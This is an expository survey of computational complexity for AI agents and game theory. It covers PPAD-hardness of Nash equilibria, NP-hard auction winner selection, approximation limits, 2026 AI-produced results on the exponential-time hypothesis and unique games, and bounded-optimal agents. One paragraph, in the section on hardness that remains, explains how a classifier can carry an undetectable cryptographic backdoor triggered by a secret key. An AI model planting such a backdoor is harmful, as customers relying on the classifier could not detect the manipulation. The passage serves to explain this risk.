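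*Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) gives the standard definition. An instance consists of two circuits, S and P, which take and return strings of *m* bits. Each string is a point in a network, and an arrow leads from *x* to *y* if S(*x*) = *y* and P(*y*) = *x*. Every point therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The line cannot branch or return to an earlier point, and there are finitely many points, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or an end of any other line in the network.

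Checking a proposed answer takes only a few runs of the circuits. But if *m* is 100, the line may pass through most of the 10³⁰ points, and following it at a billion points a second could take 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a general method that is fundamentally faster.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson devised in 1964. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm drops this requirement for one chosen action and moves through pairs of strategies that still meet it for all the others. Each pair has at most two neighbours, so the algorithm follows a line, which can end only at an equilibrium. In some games the line is exponentially long.

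Proving that the problem is also hard for PPAD requires translating circuits into games, with the players' probabilities serving as numbers. Suppose player A answers "yes" with some probability, and we want player B to answer "yes" with exactly half that probability. We add a referee who chooses left or right. The referee gets 0.5 for choosing left if A answers "yes", and 1 for choosing right if B answers "yes". B gets 1 for answering "yes" when the referee chooses left, and 1 for answering "no" when the referee chooses right.

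In every equilibrium, B's probability is half of A's. If it were less, the referee would always choose left and B would always answer "yes", and if it were more, the referee would always choose right and B would always answer "no". Both cases are contradictions. Other small groups of players can add and compare numbers, and enough of these groups together can imitate the two circuits.

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou used such groups to prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with several players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the proof to two players, which surprised many researchers because two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve.

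### Finding a good equilibrium

A game may have no equilibrium with a required property, and deciding whether it has one can be NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed this in 1989 for two-player games, where the required property is that the equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm found another proof in 2003. They turn a formula with *n* variables into a game in which each player can name a variable and a value for it, challenge the other player on a variable or a clause, or take a default action. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which each player names one of the assignment's *n* values at random and gets *n* − 1. Challenging a clause gives a player *n* if the value the other player names does not make the clause true, and 0 if it does. At least one of the *n* values makes the clause true,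 so a challenge yields at most *n* − 1 on average and neither player gains by making one. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the only equilibrium is for both players to take the default action, which gives them almost nothing.

For a formula with 10 variables, each player's payoff in the best equilibrium is 9 if the formula is satisfiable and almost 0 if it is not. Even a rough estimate of the highest equilibrium payoff is therefore NP-hard to compute.

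### Long games, teams and repeated games

A game's payoff table, like a planner's list of states, can be far larger than the rules that describe it. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under Japanese rules, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete, as is generalized chess. Both games can last exponentially many moves.

Teammates with the same goal can face an even harder problem if they observe different things and cannot communicate. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents, a short deadline, and a table that lists every state. Its intractability therefore does not depend on any unproven assumption.

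A single agent facing a hidden state can consider each sequence of observations separately, because its best next step after one sequence does not depend on what it would have done after another. An agent with a teammate doesn't know what its partner has seen, so its best action depends on the partner's plan for every sequence the partner may have observed. The same is true for the partner, so the team must choose two complete plans together. With two actions, two observations and five steps, each agent has 2³¹ plans, so there are 2⁶² (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸) pairs of plans.

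The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of tile can cover a huge grid, given rules about which types may sit next to each other. Each of two agents receives a random position on the grid, one bit at a time, and then names a tile. The team fails if the agents name different tiles for the same position or forbidden neighbours for adjacent positions. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of success only if their plans describe a valid tiling of the entire grid. Twenty bits are enough to specify a position on a grid of about a million squares.

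Zero-sum games also become harder when each side is a team whose members cannot perfectly coordinate. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding one in games with no zero-sum structure.

Repetition makes two-player games easier to solve. If the players care about their long-run average payoff, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Finding the harshest punishment one player can impose on the other is a zero-sum problem, and Michael Littman and Peter Stone used this to find equilibria of repeated two-player games in polynomial time.

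Christian Borgs and colleagues showed in 2008 that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is PPAD-hard. They add a third player to an ordinary two-player game. This player picks one of the other two and an alternative action for that player, then collects from that player whatever switching to it would have gained. The original players can avoid losses only by playing close to an equilibrium of the original game, so any method that solves the repeated game also finds an approximate equilibrium of the original one.

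### Approximate equilibria

Players may not care about tiny gains. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, where payoffs range from 0 to 1. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou showed that two players can reach ε = 0.5 with a simple procedure. The first player picks any action *i*, and the second plays *j*, the best reply to *i*. The first then finds *k*, the best reply to *j*, and plays *i* and *k* with equal probability. Each player plays a best reply at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching.

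Researchers have since reduced this error slowly. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players from about 0.339 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.31 in 2026, which means a player might still be giving up almost a third of the payoff range.

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a slower method in 2003 that works for any fixed ε. Suppose each player draws *k* actions at random from their strategy in an exact equilibrium and plays only those, with equal probability. Averages over large random samples are close to the true averages, so every action's expected payoff hardly changes if *k* is large enough. With *N* actions per player, *k* proportional to (log *N*)/ε² is enough. Because such a sample exists, a computer can find one without knowing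 the exact equilibrium by checking every possible sample of *k* actions for each player, which takes about *N*^((log *N*)/ε²) steps.

For a fixed ε, this is quasi-polynomial time. The exponent grows with the logarithm of *N*, so it only doubles when *N* rises from a thousand to a million, but halving ε multiplies it by four.

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes at least *N*^(log^(1−o(1)) *N*) steps if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD holds. Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *N* grows. This lower bound nearly matches the running time of Lipton and colleagues' method, so a substantially faster method is impossible under the hypothesis. The hypothesis states that solving End-of-a-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(*n*), where *n* is the size of the circuits' description and Ω̃ means that the exponent grows at least as fast as *n*,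 except for factors that are powers of log *n*.

This hypothesis is separate from the original exponential-time hypothesis, about the satisfiability of logical formulas, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. A faster method for formulas also speeds up End-of-a-Line, because a formula about as large as the circuits can describe a solution. But according to Computational Complexity, the exponent in OpenAI's new algorithm is proportional to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). This saves only a power of log *n* in the exponent, which Ω̃ already permits. Deng and colleagues conclude that the refutations "do not directly contradict" the hypothesis for PPAD, but an algorithm that solved formulas in time 2^(*n*^0.9) would refute it.

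The refutation affects some related results more directly. Rubinstein notes that the corresponding lower bound for finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best payoff relies on the original hypothesis, now refuted. A polynomial-time method still seems unlikely, because the reduction turns a formula with *n* variables into a game of size about 2^√*n*. Such a method would therefore solve formulas in roughly 2^√*n* steps, far faster than the new algorithms do.

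Other results of 2026 made approximation look harder. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had conjectured that in games with many players, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that leave all but a small fraction of players with little to gain by switching. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026. Babichenko and colleagues had already shown that the conjecture would imply, among other things, that finding a two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if each player may fall short of their best payoff by a small fixed percentage. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the conjecture to extend a hardness result about markets, which had covered errors that shrink as the market grows, to errors of a fixed size.

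In September, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the method of Lipton and colleagues is close to optimal even as ε shrinks, so the factor 1/ε² in the exponent is essentially unavoidable. The result assumed both the conjecture and the hypothesis for PPAD. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, so the result now depends only on the hypothesis.

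The guarantees weaken with more players. The standard polynomial-time method for *k* players reaches an error of 1 − 1/*k*, which approaches 1, a worthless guarantee, as *k* grows. Deng and colleagues showed that, if the hypothesis for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time method can achieve a fixed error below 1, even 0.99, for every number of players. They convert a small game into one with more players in which the average payoff is always close to zero. Every player could get almost 1 by switching strategies unless the players' current strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game, so any strategies with a smaller error must reveal one.

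### Auctions that need an exact answer

A designer can sometimes choose rules under which participants do best by reporting their preferences truthfully, so they don't need to predict each other. Auctions are the standard example, but the auctioneer must then compute the outcome.

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and accepts bids on bundles. The auctioneer must find the compatible bids with the highest total value, and this is NP-hard. The proof uses another NP-hard problem, finding the largest set of towns on a map with no two directly joined by a road. Each road becomes an item, and each town bids 1 for all the roads that meet there. Two bids conflict exactly when a road joins the two towns, so the winning bids identify the largest such set.

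The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction makes truthful bidding optimal by charging each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Suppose an airport sells two landing slots. Firm X values the pair at 10, firm Y values the first slot at 8, and firm Z values the second at 7. The best allocation gives the slots to Y and Z, for a total value of 15. The other firms would get a total value of 10 without Y but get 7 with Y, so Y pays 3 and gains 5.

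Any bidder's gain in this auction equals the bidder's own true value for the allocation plus everyone else's bids for it, minus an amount the bidder cannot influence. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total bid, so if Y bids truthfully, that allocation also maximizes Y's gain.

Now suppose the auctioneer saves time with a greedy method, which accepts the highest bid first and then each next-highest bid that is still compatible. The payment formula stays the same. If everyone is honest, X wins with its bid of 10, and the total value is only 10. But Y can do better by bidding 11:

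| Method | Z's bid | Y's bid | Winners | Y pays | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7 | 8 (true value) | Y and Z | 3 | 5 |
| Greedy | 7 | 8 (true value) | X | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 7 | 11 | Y and Z | 3 | 5 |
| Greedy | 1 | 8 (true value) | X | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 11 | Y and Z | 9 | −1 |

Exaggerating helps Y if Z bids 7 but costs Y money if Z bids only 1, so Y's best bid depends on what the others do. The VCG auction was meant to remove this problem. More generally, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed in 2000 that if an auction keeps the VCG payments but does not always find the best allocation, it can remain truthful only by being unreasonable in some cases, such as failing to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

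A different payment rule can restore honest bidding when each bidder wants a single known bundle. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham proposed charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. In the greedy auction above, Y would then have to pay 10 for a slot worth 8, so exaggerating no longer helps. To keep bids truthful, the designer accepts an allocation in which X wins with a value of 10, although a total of 15 was possible.

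### Whether players can reach an equilibrium

Economists use Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour in markets, traffic and many other settings. Rubinstein argues that the hardness results put this use in doubt, because if a specially designed central algorithm cannot find an equilibrium, separate, self-interested players are even less likely to reach one. The argument also covers players who learn by trial and error. If a simple learning rule led quickly to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, a computer could simulate the players to find one quickly, so P would equal PPAD.

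Defenders of equilibrium reply that simple learning rules do reach some equilibria. In one rule, a player starts with equal weights on all actions, chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the payoff that action would have earned. With 1,000 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen factor, the player's average payoff after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.019 below that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. If both players in a zero-sum game use this rule, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error below 0.04.

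In games that are not zero-sum, learning can still lead to correlated equilibria. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved this in 2000 for a rule under which players switch to an action more often the more they regret not having played it before. The players need no outside signal, such as a traffic light, because their shared history can coordinate them.

However, the record of play need not be a Nash equilibrium. If the two robots at the bridge end up taking turns, each goes half the time. But if they each went with probability 0.5 independently of each other, they would not be in equilibrium, because going would be worth −1 on average and waiting would be worth 0.

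Correlated equilibrium is also a looser prediction. At the bridge, it allows the first robot to have priority half the time, 90% of the time or always. Learning may settle on any of these, depending on how play began.

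## What the hardness results do and do not show

A hardness result is only as certain as its assumptions. In late 2026, AI systems settled several assumptions that complexity theorists had relied on for years. Even a result that needs no assumptions is a poor guide to how well a particular agent will do on the problems it actually meets.

### What the results rest on

The main results on planning, inference and games differ in how much remains to be proved:

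| Still unproved | Problems that are intractable if it holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Planning with random effects in a world described by variables; planning for a team whose members observe different things; generalized chess and Go |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP; planning without chance in a world described by variables |
| P ≠ PP | Exact inference in Bayesian networks; choosing the best action after every signal |
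| P ≠ NP | The shortest tour; approximate inference in Bayesian networks; the winning bids in a combinatorial auction; an equilibrium with a high total payoff |
| P ≠ PPAD | Any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game |

Undecidability results, such as the one for planning in a POMDP without a deadline, also need no unproven assumption. No algorithm can solve every instance of these problems, however long it runs. Any algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete or NEXP-complete problem provably takes at least 2^(*n*^*c*) steps on the hardest instances, for some fixed *c* above zero.

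These outright results work because a program with more time can simulate a faster program and then contradict it. An NP problem offers checkable evidence instead of extra time, and nobody knows how to use that evidence to contradict every fast program. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds and so had to rely on assumptions. Fortnow thought nobody could be completely confident in some of them, including the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that anyone was unlikely to disprove these soon. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the hypothesis and proved the conjecture.

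### The exponential-time hypothesis

The exponential-time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables. Checking every assignment of *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables this cuts 10³⁰ steps to 8 × 10²⁰, but the growth is still exponential. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is that such improvements have a limit because, for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps. A stronger version holds that as clauses get longer, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ.

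OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, 2026. The next day Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. For any constant *c* > 0, both algorithms take fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps when *n*, the number of variables, is large enough. They also count the satisfying assignments, which is the problem behind exact inference.

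Every lower bound that assumed either version of the hypothesis has lost its premise. One such bound concerned finding *k* nodes in a network that all link to each other. Checking every group of *k* among *n* nodes takes roughly *n*^*k* steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do fundamentally better. As Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity, the bound may still be true, but it no longer has a proof.

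None of the results in the table relied on the hypothesis. The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so 3-SAT may well be intractable. The disproved claims are mostly finer ones about exactly how much time a problem takes. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch in Computational Complexity, discusses two more that were disproved in the same month. One was the widely held belief that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* towns takes essentially *n*³ steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about *n*^2.9995 when distances are whole numbers. Even for a million towns, the smaller exponent saves less than 1% of the steps. Gasarch suggested replacing the exponential-time hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some *c* between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps.

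OpenAI's algorithm gives an agent no practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply checks every assignment for inputs below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so any input that fits in a computer's memory falls below the threshold.

### Counting and the status of P versus NP

In November 2026 both companies proved a lower bound for a counting problem. Suppose a table has a row for each of *n* robots and a column for each of *n* jobs, with a 1 where the robot can do the job and a 0 where it can't. The table's permanent is the number of ways to give each robot a different job that it can do. It is the sum, over every way of giving each robot a different job, of the product of the *n* matching entries. For two robots with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*.

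The determinant, *ad* − *bc* for a 2×2 matrix, differs from the permanent only in its minus signs, yet a computer can find it in polynomial time. Finding one workable assignment is also easy. But Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting all the workable assignments is as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a Boolean formula.

Valiant also conjectured that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit, meaning a computation built only from additions and multiplications. The conjecture is usually written VP ≠ VNP, after the arithmetic counterparts of P and NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the bounds in the two proofs. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit needs at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) operations, and OpenAI's has an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3. The Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is 1, Anthropic's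 bound equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). This eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, but the exponent grows slowly, from 2.4 when *n* is a million to 3.0 when it is a trillion. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually needed could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

The proofs need no assumption, but they don't show that counting, or exact inference, is intractable for an ordinary program, which can also inspect and compare individual bits. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates how much weaker arithmetic circuits may be. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete. The matching question for an arithmetic circuit is whether its formula ever differs from zero, which can be tested quickly by evaluating it at random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point.

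Fortnow concluded that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson was less sure, and thought nobody could know whether a proof would come the next day or in a year. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the proofs about the permanent. P versus NP was still open in early December. A proof that P ≠ NP would make the hardness results for NP, PP and PSPACE unconditional, but the result for Nash equilibrium would still depend on an assumption.

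### Worst case and typical case

Even then, intractability would apply only to the hardest instances of each size. AI planners often get around it by turning a planning problem into a logical formula. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this approach in 1992. To check whether a robot can reach its goal within 20 steps, the planner creates a variable for every switch and every possible action at each step, then adds clauses that encode the rules of the world, so that any assignment satisfying the formula gives a plan.

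A general-purpose solver then searches for a satisfying assignment, usually by conflict-driven clause learning. It guesses values one at a time and works out what they imply. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Suppose the truck can't both go north at step 1 and load a crate at the southern depot at step 2. Once the solver has added a clause for this conflict, it never tries that pair again, whatever values the other variables have. Such solvers routinely handle formulas far too large for exhaustive search. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of OpenAI's new algorithm will ever beat these solvers in practice, and remarks that real-world problems that still need P = NP are becoming hard to find.

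These solvers still take exponential time on some formulas. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning they use needs exponentially many steps to show that *n* + 1 crates don't fit into *n* slots with one crate per slot, even though this is obvious from counting.

How often an agent meets a hard formula depends on where its formulas come from. A random formula with 100 variables, 300 clauses and three variables per clause has on average about 5 trillion satisfying assignments, and a solver soon finds one. With 600 clauses the average is 0.00002, so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, and a solver tends to reach contradictions early. Solvers take longest at around 430 clauses. An agent whose problems resemble either easy group may therefore almost never make a mistake, even though satisfiability in general is NP-complete.

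### General and structured problems

Sometimes the structure of the world rules out hard instances altogether. Exact inference is intractable for Bayesian networks in general if P differs from PP, but not for a chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before it. Speech recognition programs long used models of this shape. To predict a true-or-false variable from its predecessor, the agent computes

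P(*x*ₜ₊₁) = Σ P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ) × P(*x*ₜ),

where the sum is over the two values of *x*ₜ. Each step takes four multiplications, so a chain of 60 variables takes 236, even though the variables have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations. Judea Pearl extended the method to trees in 1982.

For other networks, the agent can group the variables into overlapping clusters and pass probabilities between them. Computation time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, but only linearly with the number of clusters. Sixty clusters of 5 binary variables need tables with 1,920 entries in all. If each cluster contains 40 variables, the tables need about 66 trillion entries.

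A designer who can't find such structure in the world may instead impose it on the agent's model, for example by leaving out weak links between variables. The agent then computes exact answers from an inaccurate model. An observer may attribute its errors to false beliefs rather than to limited computing time.

### Exact and approximate answers

An agent may also accept an answer that is good enough. Suppose a company wants to post security robots at road junctions so that every road has a robot at one or both ends. Finding the smallest number of robots is NP-hard, but a simple method never uses more than twice that number. The company checks each road in turn and, if neither end has a robot, posts one at each end. If it posts robots this way for ten roads, it uses 20 robots. No two of those ten roads share a junction, so any solution needs at least ten robots.

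For decades nobody could find a fast method that guaranteed 1.9 times the minimum, or prove that none exists if P ≠ NP. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot put forward in 2002, would settle the question if true. A unique game has many variables and a set of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture says that if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for any stricter pair of percentages. In Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Ben Brubaker summarizes the conjecture as the claim that a problem with many constraints can be extremely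 hard even for someone who will accept a poor approximation.

Khot and Oded Regev showed that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 for the security robots is NP-hard. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's computer-checked proof of the conjecture among the results of October 6. The simple method's guarantee is therefore essentially the best possible, assuming only that P differs from NP.

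The theorem also makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better on many other optimization problems than semidefinite programming, a standard technique that replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities and then rounds the result (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One such problem is splitting a group of agents into two teams so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible end up apart. Assigning each agent by a coin flip separates half the pairs on average. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. OpenAI also proved this limit without using the conjecture. These guarantees describe the worst instance, however, and both methods often come much closer to the optimum.

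### Growth and fixed size

A hardness result describes how running time grows with instance size, but many agents face a problem of a single size. One example is heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. Its difficulty depends on the number of information sets, each of which represents everything a player knows when making a decision: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The game has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ if hands that differ only by a swap of suits count as the same.

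Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta effectively solved the game in 2015. Their program played against itself and, at each information set, shifted towards the actions it most regretted not having taken. In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of learning leads to a Nash equilibrium. After the program had trained for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, a perfect opponent could win no more than about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, which is still too few to distinguish a loss that small from luck.

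Success at one size does not carry over to larger games. If players may choose how much to bet, the number of information sets rises above 10¹⁶⁰, too many for any computer to store a strategy for each. Programs have beaten leading professionals at that version, but nobody has solved it. Slower growth in running time also does not guarantee that an algorithm is useful at a given size. The running time of OpenAI's method for 3-SAT grows more slowly than that of any earlier method, but the method is useless at every size that occurs in practice.

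### Hardness that remains

These gaps do not always help, because some problems are hard to approximate even roughly. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any fixed factor, the largest set of towns with no two directly joined by a road. A combinatorial auction can encode this problem, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an auctioneer even 1% of the best total value in every auction. Approximation is also hard in general for POMDPs, for Nash equilibria with a small error, and for an agent that must do well after every signal, as Liu showed.

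Even if typical instances are easy, that is little help when an opponent picks the instances. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover the primes from the product. Several encryption systems depend on this problem being hard for typical, randomly chosen primes. Fortnow observes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken. Cryptography needs more than P ≠ NP, because hard instances might exist without a fast way to produce them along with their solutions.

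The same techniques can be used against AI systems. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a company that trains a classifier for a customer could hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then change how the classifier labels an input by altering the input slightly. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a customer who can only test the classifier's outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a version without the backdoor. An agent that must decide whether to trust the classifier therefore faces an instance that was deliberately made hard.

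### What the theorems leave open about errors

If a problem is intractable, every agent that runs in polynomial time, including designs nobody has thought of yet, makes mistakes on infinitely many instances. If there were only finitely many mistakes, the designers could store the right answers to those instances in a table, and the agent would then solve the whole problem in polynomial time, which is impossible for an intractable problem.

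A hardness theorem doesn't identify the instances on which a particular agent will fail, or show how serious its mistakes will be. A planner that relies on clause learning may run out of time when there are more crates than slots, while a planner that can count solves that problem at once but fails on others. An agent that simulates a noisy test may choose wrongly only when two actions are almost equally good, while another agent with the same computing time may choose wrongly when much is at stake.

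Intractability also does not determine the direction of an agent's errors. Suppose two dispatch programs must decide whether a van can visit all of a day's customers within 100 km. Both run the same search and give up after one minute. One then answers "no" and sometimes rejects work that the van could have done, while the other answers "yes" and sometimes accepts work that the van can't do. They run out of time on the same days, but they err systematically in opposite directions and never on the same day. Predicting the direction of an agent's errors requires a separate model of how it uses its limited computation and what it does when that runs out.

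## Models that count the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon's 1955 model of a limited agent is a rule for when to stop searching. The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Economists call this satisficing. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the idea suits agents built on language models, which generally can't compare all courses of action and have to settle for one that looks adequate.

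How well satisficing works depends on the aspiration level. Suppose a purchasing agent asks suppliers for offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each request costs 2. If it accepts anything above 50, it makes 2 requests on average and gets an offer worth 75, which leaves 71 after costs. If it accepts only offers above 95, it gets 97.5 on average but makes 20 requests, which leaves 57.5. The best aspiration level is 80, which takes 5 requests on average and gets an offer worth 90, leaving 80 after costs. With an offer of 80 in hand, one more request has a 20% chance of improving on it, by 10 on average, so the expected gain of 2 equals the cost of the request.

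This calculation requires the agent to know how offers vary. Simon thought people rarely know enough for this and suggested that they adjust the level by experience, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not.

### The value of one more step

An agent can treat a step of thinking like a request for another offer. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step:

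value of computation = E[max EU(*a*) after the step] − max EU(*a*) before the step − cost

*On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) traces the use of this idea in AI back at least to Eric Horvitz's work in 1987. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald soon developed a general method for estimating the value of individual computations.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 16 or 2 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that stops thinking now takes A and gets 10. If a computation would reveal what B is worth, the agent could take B when it is worth 16 and A when B is worth 2, for an average of (16 + 10)/2 = 13. The computation improves the expected result by 3, so it is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

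The gain comes only from cases in which the agent changes its mind. If B were worth either 9.5 or 8.5, its average would still be 9, but the computation would be worthless because the agent would take A whatever it learned. An unreliable computation is worth less than a reliable one. If it correctly identifies B's value only three times in four, B is worth 12.5 on average when the computation favours it, and the agent's expected result rises only to 11.25.

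Judging each step separately can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose B's worth is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 2 or 6. Learning one part raises B's expected worth to 10 at most, no better than A, so the step seems worthless. But if the first part is 6, learning the second has an even chance of showing that B is worth 12. An agent that considers both steps together should start thinking if each step costs less than a third of a unit. Das notes that almost all the algorithms in this tradition are short-sighted.

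These calculations also take thought. To find out that thinking was worth 3, the agent had to work out what B might be worth and how likely each case was. As Das recounts, the economist John Conlisk described the resulting regress in 1996. Let F(*P*) be the problem of solving the original problem *P* while taking the cost of thinking into account. Solving F(*P*) takes thought too, so the agent should solve F(F(*P*)), then F(F(F(*P*))), and so on without end. Researchers usually stop at F(*P*) and assume it is close enough. This is reasonable if a quick rule of thumb controls a long computation, but deciding exactly how to think is often harder than the original problem.

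### Choosing a program instead of a decision

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress by looking for the best program instead of the best way to make each decision. They distinguished four standards of rationality, which the table applies to chess.

| Standard | What the agent does | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the best action at every moment, as if computing took no time | Always makes the best move at once |
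| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking | Finds the best move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Carries out the best combination of computation and action for each decision | Examines exactly the positions that lead to the best choice in the time available |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run | Scores as many points as any program could on the same computer |

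Metalevel rationality leads to a regress because choosing which computations to run also takes computation. The agent would have to make that choice perfectly without spending any time on it. Under bounded optimality, the designer instead compares whole programs by their results. A program may estimate the value of its own computations or follow a fixed routine, depending on which gets better results.

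Let *L* be the set of programs that a machine *M* can run, and let V(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of running program *l* on that machine in environment *E*. If the agent will face environment *E* with probability *p*(*E*), the bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = the program *l* in *L* that maximizes Σ *p*(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*).

A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same sum over every possible way of responding to observations, including ways that no program on *M* could carry out in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would find the best move in every position, but it would run out of time in every tournament game. A given machine, however, can hold only a finite number of programs (about 2^67,000,000 for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory), so at least one of them must have the highest expected score.

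A bounded-optimal agent can still choose poorly in a particular situation, even when a better choice would have been easy to compute. A program that handled this situation better might use time or memory that is more useful in other situations.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simulated machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. The machine has a set of neural networks, and the slower ones read postcodes more accurately. It runs them in a fixed order until the next letter arrives, then uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

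If the machine knows when the next letter will come, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs *c*, it is the network with the highest accuracy minus *c* times its running time. A sequence of networks can be better if the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unread letter is worth nothing. The fast network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, while the slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time:

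| Program | Calculation | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.9 × 60% | 54% |
| Slow only | 0.5 × 90% | 45% |
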